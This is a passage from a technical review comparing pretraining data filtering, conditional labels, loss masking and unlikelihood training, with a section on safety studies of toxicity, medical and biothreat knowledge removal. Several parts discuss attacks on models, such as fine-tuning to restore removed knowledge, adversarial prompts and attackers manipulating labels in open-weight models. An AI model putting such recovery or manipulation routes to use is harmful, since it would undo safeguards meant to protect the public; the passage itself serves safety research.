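At this model size, 10²¹ operations are enough to train on about 22 billion tokens, or fewer if labelling takes a noticeable share of the compute. No version made more than eight passes over its data, so the top tier must hold roughly two billion tokens or more, out of about six billion in the whole collection. This filter was much milder than DCLM-Baseline's, but it still kept too little text for a long run.

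However, every version had quality labels, including the one with only the top tier, and the versions differed only in how many tiers they kept. The experiment is therefore good evidence that discarding the lower tiers hurts when the text has labels, but it can't show that the labels make the lower tiers useful. Showing that would require a comparison with the same versions without labels.

Cui and colleagues do compare labelled with ordinary training on the full mathematical collection. The labelled model's score depends on which label precedes the question:

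| Training | Label at test time | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Best choice, or none | 43.9 | 38.9 |
| Labelled | None | 48.2 | 35.2 |
| Labelled | "Low" | 28.7 | 34.4 |
| Labelled | "Medium" | 52.1 | 45.1 |
| Labelled | "Medium-high" | 49.1 | 49.0 |
| Labelled | "High" | 49.4 | 48.5 |

The reported gains of 8.2 and 10.1 points use the best label for each benchmark. With "high" for both, the gains are still large, at 5.5 and 9.6 points. On code, "medium-low" worked best. The "high" tier made up only about 3.5% of the code collection, and it apparently taught the model a style more than a standard of quality. When given the "high" label, the model wrote longer programs and relied more often on outside libraries that the test didn't provide.

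Experiments like these are the basis for the claim that labelling makes training up to 2.8 times as compute-efficient. On the most favourable benchmark, ordinary training needed 2.8 times as much compute to reach the same score, with the judge's compute included. On some benchmarks it never reached the same score. The ratio appears to cover only the additional training on mathematics or code. Both models also share the first 95 billion tokens of training, which took about 4.3 × 10²¹ operations. If labelled training then took 10²¹ operations and ordinary training 2.8 × 10²¹, ordinary training would use 1.3 times as much compute over the whole process.

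Labels still had an advantage in models that had already received much more training, but the advantage was harder to interpret. Cui and colleagues took a 12-billion-parameter model that had seen 18 trillion tokens and trained it further on mathematics. Its GSM8K score fell from 92.1 to 78.3 with ordinary training and to 87.5 with labels, so labels only reduced the loss. The results on code were more encouraging. One benchmark score rose from 59.0 to 70.0 with labels, although on another benchmark the model trained with labels scored 4.7 points lower than the one with ordinary training.

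Labeling documents with the address of the website they came from takes less compute, because it requires no judge. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, a 1.6-billion-parameter model was trained on 160 billion tokens with these addresses included, except during the last 10% of training, when they were removed so that the model would also work on plain text. It averaged 56.7 on ten benchmarks, the same as an ordinary model trained on 240 billion tokens. An ordinary model trained on 160 billion tokens averaged 55.7, and one trained on the best-scoring 70% of a larger sample averaged 56.0. The researchers don't claim that addresses consistently beat filtering, and they trained each model only once.

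Training with web addresses raised the benchmark average, but the model predicted held-out text slightly worse than the ordinary model trained on the same number of tokens. Loss and benchmark scores can therefore rank training data differently. This is a reason for caution about the crossing points of Mohri and colleagues, which are based on loss, and about comparing them directly with the benchmark scores of Fang and colleagues.

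### Ability is not good behaviour

Nearly all of these results are about how well a model predicts text, solves problems or writes programs. They don't imply that a large model trained on the whole web will avoid writing harmful text. Training on insults and threats may well improve a model's predictions, partly by making it better at predicting insults and threats.

A formula from the appendix to Mohri and colleagues' paper helps to show how far the two can come apart. They imagine a large, thoroughly trained model that gives each possible answer the probability it has in similar training examples. Let p be the share of those examples with the right answer, u the fraction of right examples that a filter keeps, and v the fraction of wrong ones. Filtering then lowers the loss on the right answer by

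−log(p + (1 − p)·v/u)

which is positive whenever the filter keeps a smaller fraction of the wrong examples than of the right ones.

Now suppose that any polite continuation counts as right and an insult counts as wrong. Insults follow a certain context 5% of the time, and a filter keeps all the polite examples but only a tenth of the insults. The loss falls by 0.046, but only in such contexts, so the average loss over ordinary web text would barely change. Yet the model's rate of insults in that context falls from 5% to about 0.5%. The filter would look almost useless by the standard of Mohri and colleagues, even though it would prevent most of the insults that a developer worried about toxicity wants to avoid.

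More compute would not close this gap, since it only brings an ordinary model closer to the insult rate of its training text. Mohri and colleagues themselves expect filtering to matter where a model would learn the wrong answer from its training text, as with a corpus that keeps naming Copenhagen as the capital of France. They found little such text in Common Crawl when they checked it against exam questions. On astronomy, an average of 2.0 documents supported the correct answer to a question and 0.14 contradicted it. But they checked only facts, and a developer may not want a model to write insults even if they contradict no fact.

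Conditional training can keep the benefit of text that filtering would remove while steering the model away from it. This should become more attractive as the compute budget grows, because a filtered model would have to repeat its remaining text more and more. If larger models do keep different kinds of text apart more easily, they may also separate "good" text from "bad" more cleanly, but scale doesn't correct the classifier's mistakes.

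There is little evidence on whether the alignment advantage lasts as compute increases. The model trained with web addresses used about 1.5 × 10²¹ operations, 600 times as many as each of Korbak and colleagues' models, and a Wikipedia address still made its samples less toxic. So a label can influence toxicity at that scale, but the experiment did not compare it with a toxicity filter. Cui and colleagues worked with larger models but did not measure toxicity.

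## How safety studies since 2025 matched their budgets

Developers filter pretraining data for safety either to keep a model from learning something, such as how to make a virus more infectious, or to keep it from behaving in some way, such as insulting people. A model that never learned virology can't teach it, but almost any fluent model can write an insult, because insults consist mostly of ordinary words. A method that works well for one aim may therefore work badly for the other.

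*Deep Ignorance* and Rathi and Radford deal with missing knowledge, about biological weapons in one case and medicine in the other. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, and Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, study toxic language. Sam and colleagues measure how often models go along with harmful requests, and Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, measure how often image generators produce unsafe pictures. They held different things equal:

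| Study | Equal across models | Not equal |
|---|---|---|
| *Deep Ignorance* | Pool and tokens seen | Unique tokens, by about 8% |
| Rathi and Radford | Model sizes and, apparently, tokens seen | Tokens the model learns to predict |
| Wang and colleagues | Starting model and tokens seen | Tokens the model learns to predict, by up to 3% |
| Li and colleagues | Clean tokens | Total tokens and compute, by up to 28% |
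| Sam and colleagues | Tokens seen | Amount of added safety data |
| Friedrich and colleagues | Training steps and images per step | Dataset size, on purpose |

### Deleting one document in twelve

The models in *Deep Ignorance* have 6.9 billion parameters, and each trained on 550 billion tokens. The main phase used 500 billion tokens of web text, and the final phase used 50 billion tokens that included more instructional and specialised material. The stronger of two filters used only a list of blocked terms, and it deleted 8.42% of the documents in the main phase and 9.36% in the final phase. The filtered models trained for slightly more than one epoch to reach 550 billion tokens, so the study used design B (repetition) with a mild filter.

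If the deleted documents were of average length, the main phase had 458 billion unique tokens and lasted 1.09 epochs. About 42 billion of its tokens were repeats, and none appeared more than twice. The true number of epochs may be somewhat higher, because longer documents are more likely to contain two blocked terms. If the deleted documents were twice as long as average, the main phase lasted 1.20 epochs. Even then, the loss from repetition was no more than about 1% of the budget, according to the effective-data formula.

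So repetition is a small confound here. The filtered models showed no loss of general ability. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of related biology text, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after pretraining. Repeating harmless text could not have produced that resistance. With a filter this mild, the choice of design hardly matters, because stopping early would have shortened training by 8% and adding fresh text would have required a pool only 9% larger.

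The change in subject matter is a bigger concern. A list that includes words like "pathogen" also catches harmless biology, so filtering may reduce the model's knowledge of dangerous biology partly by removing biology of any kind. To address this in one version of the final phase, the researchers ran a classifier on the documents that the list had flagged and removed those that failed, which were 4.96% of all documents in that phase. They replaced these with flagged documents that had passed, which kept the share of scientific text about the same.

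Replacing dangerous biology with harmless biology is a better control than replacing it with random web text, because it changes the kind of biology but not the amount. However, the replacement covers only 50 billion of the 550 billion tokens. This model had the same strongly filtered main phase as the other model, so it also missed most of the harmless biology in that phase. A full test would make the replacement throughout training.

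Labelling added little to the total compute. Searching for blocked terms needs only ordinary processors, and the classifier ran only on the flagged documents, using an estimated 0.83% as much compute as training. The comparison is therefore compute-matched to within 1%. It supports the claim that a developer can remove a narrow field of knowledge by filtering with almost no extra compute. It doesn't show how filtering compares with conditional training or unlikelihood, because the researchers tested neither.

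### Tokens processed and tokens learned from

Rathi and Radford tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology, as a stand-in for removing more dangerous knowledge. They compared deleting whole documents with two ways of filtering individual tokens. In loss masking, the model reads a medical token as context but does not learn to predict it. Removal also replaces the token with a placeholder, so the model can't use it as context.

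In the sentence "After her bypass operation she took the train home," loss masking never trains the model to produce "bypass operation", but the model can use those words to predict the rest. Removal replaces them with placeholders, so the model has to predict the train journey without that context. Masking keeps the text coherent, but the model may learn something about surgery because doing so helps it predict the ordinary words nearby.

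A model trained with masking learns to predict fewer tokens than it processes. Rathi and Radford's largest model, which has 1.8 billion parameters, would process about 36 billion tokens at 20 tokens per parameter. If the classifier flagged 20% of them, the model would learn to predict only about 29 billion. To learn to predict 36 billion, it would have to process 45 billion, which takes 25% more compute.

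The appendix gives one batch size for all models and compares them by compute, but does not specify which of the two counts determined the length of a run. Tokens processed is the more natural reading, because masked tokens use compute too. If so, masking hardly reduces the amount of useful text. Masked and unfiltered models with the same budget process the same documents, and the masked model learns from all the same tokens except the medical ones and any that the classifier flagged by mistake.

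Deleting documents is less precise than masking tokens. Rathi and Radford's document classifier flagged 18% of documents, but only about half of the tokens in them were medical. Suppose documents are equally long and 20 of every 100 tokens in the pool are medical. Deleting the flagged documents removes 9 medical and 9 harmless tokens, leaving 11 medical and 71 harmless. If fresh documents from the same pool, filtered the same way, fill the gap, a 100-token budget contains about 13 medical and 87 harmless tokens. With perfect masking, the model would learn from 80 harmless tokens and no medical ones.

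In this example, the document-filtered model learns from more harmless text than the masked one. Yet when Rathi and Radford varied the strictness of both kinds of filter, token filtering gave a lower loss on biology at any given loss on medicine. The difference in the number of tokens learned from can't explain this advantage, since it favours document filtering. But if Rathi and Radford didn't replace the removed documents with fresh text, the document-filtered models had shorter training runs, which could explain part of the advantage.

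### A slowdown of 7,000 times

Rathi and Radford use design E, matching by outcome, to compare C_f, the compute that trained the filtered model, with C_b, the compute an unfiltered model needs for the same medical loss. Their appendix defines the relative slowdown as

C_b / C_f

This ratio is below 1 whenever filtering works. In their abstract and main text, they report its inverse. For the 1.8-billion-parameter models, that is a slowdown of over 7,000 times for token removal and about 30 times for document filtering, so the ratios as defined are about 0.00014 and 0.033.

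Loss falls slowly as compute grows, so a moderate difference in loss corresponds to a very large difference in compute. A 7,000-fold slowdown therefore does not mean that the filtered model is 7,000 times worse at medicine. If the loss of unfiltered models is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is compute, a 30-fold slowdown means a medical loss 19% higher than an unfiltered model's, and a 7,000-fold slowdown means one 56% higher. The two methods' slowdowns differ by a factor of more than 200, but their losses differ by a factor of only about 1.3.

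The larger number, 7,000, may also lie outside the range of the experiment. By C ≈ 6ND, training a compute-optimal model takes about 4 × 10²⁰ operations at 1.8 billion parameters and about 4.5 × 10¹⁷ at 61 million, a ratio of roughly 900. An unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the largest model's compute would therefore be well below the smallest size in the series. The table of training settings also lists a 13-million-parameter model, which would be small enough, but the paper describes the series as starting at 61 million. If the unfiltered curve also starts there, the 7,000 figure is an extrapolation. The figure of 30 for document filtering is well within the range.

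Token removal very probably works much better than document filtering, because the exam results also support that conclusion. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, while their science and humanities scores did not noticeably fall. Rathi and Radford added these tests because loss overstates the success of masking, which acts directly on the loss for medical tokens.

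Labelling takes a larger share of compute than in *Deep Ignorance*. The token classifier combines two networks, one processing text forwards and the other backwards. If each has 224 million parameters, as the description suggests, labelling takes about 8% as much compute as training the largest model, and 29% as much as training the 521-million-parameter model. Adding this to C_f would hardly change a ratio of 30, let alone one of 7,000. The labelling compute matters more to a developer who wants to train one small model.

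### Recognising toxic text without writing it

Loss masking preserves context, which may be an advantage for toxic language. Wang and colleagues wanted a model that recognises toxic text but doesn't write it. They started with a checkpoint from shortly before the end of pretraining for OLMo 1B, an open model trained on text filtered for toxicity, and trained it for the remaining 1,020 steps, or about 4 billion tokens. In every run except the original one, Reddit posts replaced some of the usual text.

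The Reddit documents had all failed a toxicity filter and contained 212 million tokens, about 5% of the budget. A classifier sorted their sentences into three groups, which the runs used differently:

| Run | Harmless, 97M tokens | Possibly toxic, 81M | Definitely toxic, 34M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original OLMo | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Sentence filtering | Learned | Absent | Absent |
| Ordinary training | Learned | Learned | Learned |
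| Loss masking | Learned | Context only | Context only |
| Unlikelihood | Learned | Learned | Pushed down |

The sentence-filtered run is the baseline that the 2023 benchmark lacked. It removes the sentences that loss masking leaves in as context, so both methods target the same sentences. Their budgets are also nearly equal, since the masked model has 115 million fewer tokens to learn from, less than 3% of the total. Both models predicted ordinary new text equally well.

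Wang and colleagues tested recognition by training a simple classifier on each model's internal activations to separate toxic comments from harmless ones. Sentence filtering did no better than the original model, so exposure to Reddit alone did not help. Loss masking and unlikelihood both did better than ordinary training on all the toxic text. On prompts that tend to provoke toxicity, ordinary training produced by far the most toxic text and the original model the least. Both new methods balanced recognizing toxicity and avoiding toxic output better than the baselines. The ranking held after instruction tuning. Each method had three runs with different data orders and Reddit samples, so chance variation between runs is unlikely to explain the results.

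The comparison between masking and unlikelihood is less even, because Wang and colleagues masked both toxic groups but applied unlikelihood only to the definitely toxic one. Penalising the possibly toxic sentences as well had slightly damaged the model. Even with the narrower target, unlikelihood made harmless Reddit text harder to predict. Perplexity on that text, which is higher when prediction is worse, was 17.9, compared with 17.1 for masking and 17.4 for ordinary training. This fits the calculation that unlikelihood also lowers the probability of ordinary words that occur in penalised sentences.

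They also ran shorter experiments of 1 billion tokens, of which 20 to 320 million came from toxic Reddit documents. As the amount of toxic text grew, the masked model kept getting better at recognition, and the toxicity of its output rose much less than under ordinary training. These runs had one seed each. The largest amount of Reddit text took up about a third of the budget, so those models also trained on much less of the usual text.

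Masking can reduce what the model learns. In a separate fine-tuning experiment on fictional authors, Wang and colleagues treated the authors' names as the undesirable tokens. The model gave a name in 34.3% of answers after ordinary training, 4.1% after masking and 1.5% after unlikelihood training. But only 20.8% of answers were fully correct after masking, compared with 28.2% after ordinary training, although all three methods used the same text and the same number of passes. Learning to predict the names may have helped the model connect each author with the facts.

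All the toxicity results come from the last few billion tokens of a long run on filtered text. They show that a developer can add toxic text late, as context, and make the model better at recognizing toxicity with little downside. No one has tested whether masking also beats filtering over a full pretraining run.

### Adding toxic posts to clean text

Li and colleagues went further and trained on toxic posts in the ordinary way. They argue that training on such posts makes a model represent toxicity more distinctly, so developers can suppress it more easily afterwards. They trained one-billion-parameter models on C4, a cleaned web corpus, and added posts from 4chan, a forum known for abuse, in amounts from 0% to 25%.

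"When Bad Data Leads to Good Models" held the amount of clean text constant and added 4chan posts, so the total grew from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. The model with the most toxic text therefore trained on 28% more tokens than the clean one, and the model with 10% toxic text trained on about a tenth more. If the pool is C4 plus the 4chan posts, the clean model is a filtered model that trained on fewer tokens, as in design A. Because every model saw the same amount of clean text, a lack of it can't explain any harm from the toxic posts. But any benefit could come from either the toxic posts or the longer training.

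Longer training is probably not the reason. On ordinary web text, the 10% model had a loss of 2.62 against 2.60 for the clean model, so the extra tokens did not make it better at language in general. Training a clean model on about 22 billion tokens of C4 would settle this, using roughly a tenth more compute than the original clean run. The Reddit experiment by Wang and colleagues is evidence against the explanation that the model benefited from informal forum posts, toxic or not, because harmless sentences from Reddit did not improve recognition.

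The size of the benefit depends on how much ability the developer will give up. Besides a prompt asking for respectful output, Li and colleagues used steering, which shifts the model's internal activations away from toxicity as it writes. Stronger steering lowers toxicity but raises the loss. The 10% model's loss also rises faster than the clean model's, so comparing both at "strong" flatters the toxic data. The table pairs settings with similar losses instead. Toxicity scores run from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts, Toxigen and RealToxicityPrompts:

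| Model and treatment | Toxigen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, none | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 10% toxic, none | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Clean, prompt | 32.1 | 31.0 | 2.62 |
| 10% toxic, prompt | 29.1 | 24.8 | 2.62 |
| Clean, medium steering | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| 10% toxic, weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Clean, strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% toxic, medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |

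Without any treatment, the model trained on toxic posts is clearly more toxic. With a prompt or light steering, it does better on both Toxigen and RealToxicityPrompts. With heavier steering, it still does much better on Toxigen but slightly worse on RealToxicityPrompts. The claim that toxic data makes later detoxification easier therefore holds up fairly well, though less consistently than the comparison at equal steering strength suggests.

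Other treatments gave mixed results. After DPO, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, the Toxigen score was 38.9 for the clean model and 27.5 for the 10% model. After ordinary instruction fine-tuning, the scores were 39.3 and 37.6, a much smaller gain. With strong steering, automatically generated attacks succeeded 46% of the time against the clean model and 38.5% of the time against the 10% model. With 200 prompts, that gap is about 1.5 standard errors, so it may be chance.

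Li and colleagues also tested two methods that resemble conditional training. One labels each sentence with a toxicity score, and the other adds a phrase calling it toxic or non-toxic. Both did worse than weak steering of the 10% model on both sets of prompts. But if the labelled models trained only on C4, their data contained very little toxic text to label, and the comparison is unfair. A fair test would give every method the same mixture of C4 and 4chan.

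### Separating strictness from dataset size

Friedrich and colleagues used a size-matched control to separate a filter's strictness from the size of the dataset it leaves. They trained image generators with 1.2 billion parameters for 100,000 steps of 256 images each, or 25.6 million images seen. One filter removed every image that a single safety classifier considered unsafe. A stricter one removed every image that any of four classifiers flagged. They trained a model on each filtered dataset and on a subset of 769,000 images from each, then measured how often the models produced unsafe images in response to 10,000 prompts, most of them adversarial:

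| Filter | Full filtered set | 769,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| Four classifiers | 13.6% (6.69M images) | 13.8% |
| One classifier | 16.6% (7.85M images) | 15.3% |

The stricter filter lowers the rate by 1.5 points on the small sets, which are equal in size, and by 3.0 points on the full sets, which differ only moderately in size. Each rate has a standard error of about 0.4 points, so both differences are probably real, but whether strictness matters more with larger datasets is uncertain. A reader who saw only the small strict set and the full loose set would attribute the whole 2.8-point difference between them to strictness, even though the sets also differ in size.

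The same table shows that repetition mattered little. Training made about 4 passes over the full strict set and about 33 over the small one, but the two models' unsafe rates differ by only 0.2 points. For the looser filter, the smaller dataset gave a slightly safer model, which may be chance. Much heavier repetition seemed to do some harm. Among datasets with 1.2% unsafe images, the unsafe rate was 20.6% with 7.94 million images, 21.5% with 1 million, and 23.5% with 100,000, where the model trained on each image about 256 times.

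Friedrich and colleagues also tested whether the number of unsafe images or their share of the dataset matters. They placed the same 96,000 unsafe images in a set of 7.94 million and in one of 1 million. The unsafe rate was 20.6% with the larger set and 26.2% with the smaller, so the number of unsafe images alone doesn't determine the rate. But both models trained for the same number of steps, so the one trained on the smaller set saw each unsafe image about 26 times instead of 3, and total exposure rose along with the share.

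To separate share from exposure, they trained a model on data with 0.6% unsafe images for 200,000 steps. Its rate was 18.4% after 100,000 steps and 18.8% at the end. Doubling the share to 1.2% without extra steps raised the rate by 1.6 points. At least between these two settings, the share mattered more than total exposure. If text models behave the same way, a second epoch on filtered text would not by itself make a model ruder, even though it would repeat everything the filter missed. Image generators are different enough that this would need to be tested on text.

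Filtering did not measurably reduce image quality, but the single-classifier filter removed only 1.2% of the images. As in *Deep Ignorance*, such a mild filter provides little evidence about how a strict one would affect model quality. Later fine-tuning on entirely safe images also reduced the benefit of filtering, raising the cleanest model's unsafe rate from 16.6% to 25.3%, although that model remained safer than those pretrained on more unsafe images.

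### Knowledge and behaviour need different treatment

A model can refuse medical questions without knowing medicine, though it may need to know what toxicity looks like to avoid it. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with token removal refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary questions. Loss masking led to slightly fewer refusals than no filtering. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

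They suggest that refusing to discuss medicine only requires a model to tell familiar text from unfamiliar text. Toxic remarks are harder to separate because their words also appear in harmless sentences that the model has read. In a further test that fits this explanation, token-filtered models distinguished medical from other text about as well as the unfiltered model, but were much worse at distinguishing neurology papers from infectious disease papers.

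In the experiment by Sam and colleagues, the model pretrained only on filtered text was the least safe on harmful requests under ordinary sampling. Models that also got rewritten harmful passages and refusals were safer. These additions caused no visible loss of ability. Average scores on seven ability tests ranged from 35.6% to 37.2%, and the model that had the additions from the start scored highest.

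The runs used equal numbers of tokens but different amounts of compute. An 8-billion-parameter model rewrote the harmful passages, which takes about 16 billion operations per generated token, while training the 1.7-billion-parameter model on that token takes only about 10 billion. The comparison also changes both the content and the amount of safety data, because the additions explain why something is dangerous or show a refusal. It supports adding such material to filtered text, but it is not evidence for training on the original harmful passages.

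The timing results for the two aims are both compatible with filtering early and adding carefully prepared examples later. Rathi and Radford found that starting loss masking 40% of the way through training made it about ten times less effective, measured by the slowdown. Their models learned from unfiltered medical text until masking began. Sam and colleagues often got safer models by waiting until 20% or 60% of the way through training to add such examples, but they used a safety filter from the beginning.

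Keeping undesirable text as context is also a disadvantage when the aim is to keep a model ignorant of a subject. Rathi and Radford measured how many tokens of medical text were needed to restore a model's lost ability through fine-tuning. The document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as many tokens as a model that had undergone unlearning, a procedure that tries to erase knowledge after pretraining. The masked model needed 3 times as many, and the model with placeholders needed 13 times as many. Masking therefore seems to leave the model with some understanding of medicine that an attacker can build on. Wang and colleagues masked toxic text because they wanted their model to keep that kind of understanding of toxicity.

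Conditional training would be a poor choice for dangerous knowledge because the model learns the dangerous text in full and associates it with the label "bad". Wang and colleagues point out that attackers could manipulate such labels in a model whose parameters are public. Filtering avoids this problem, but the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt.
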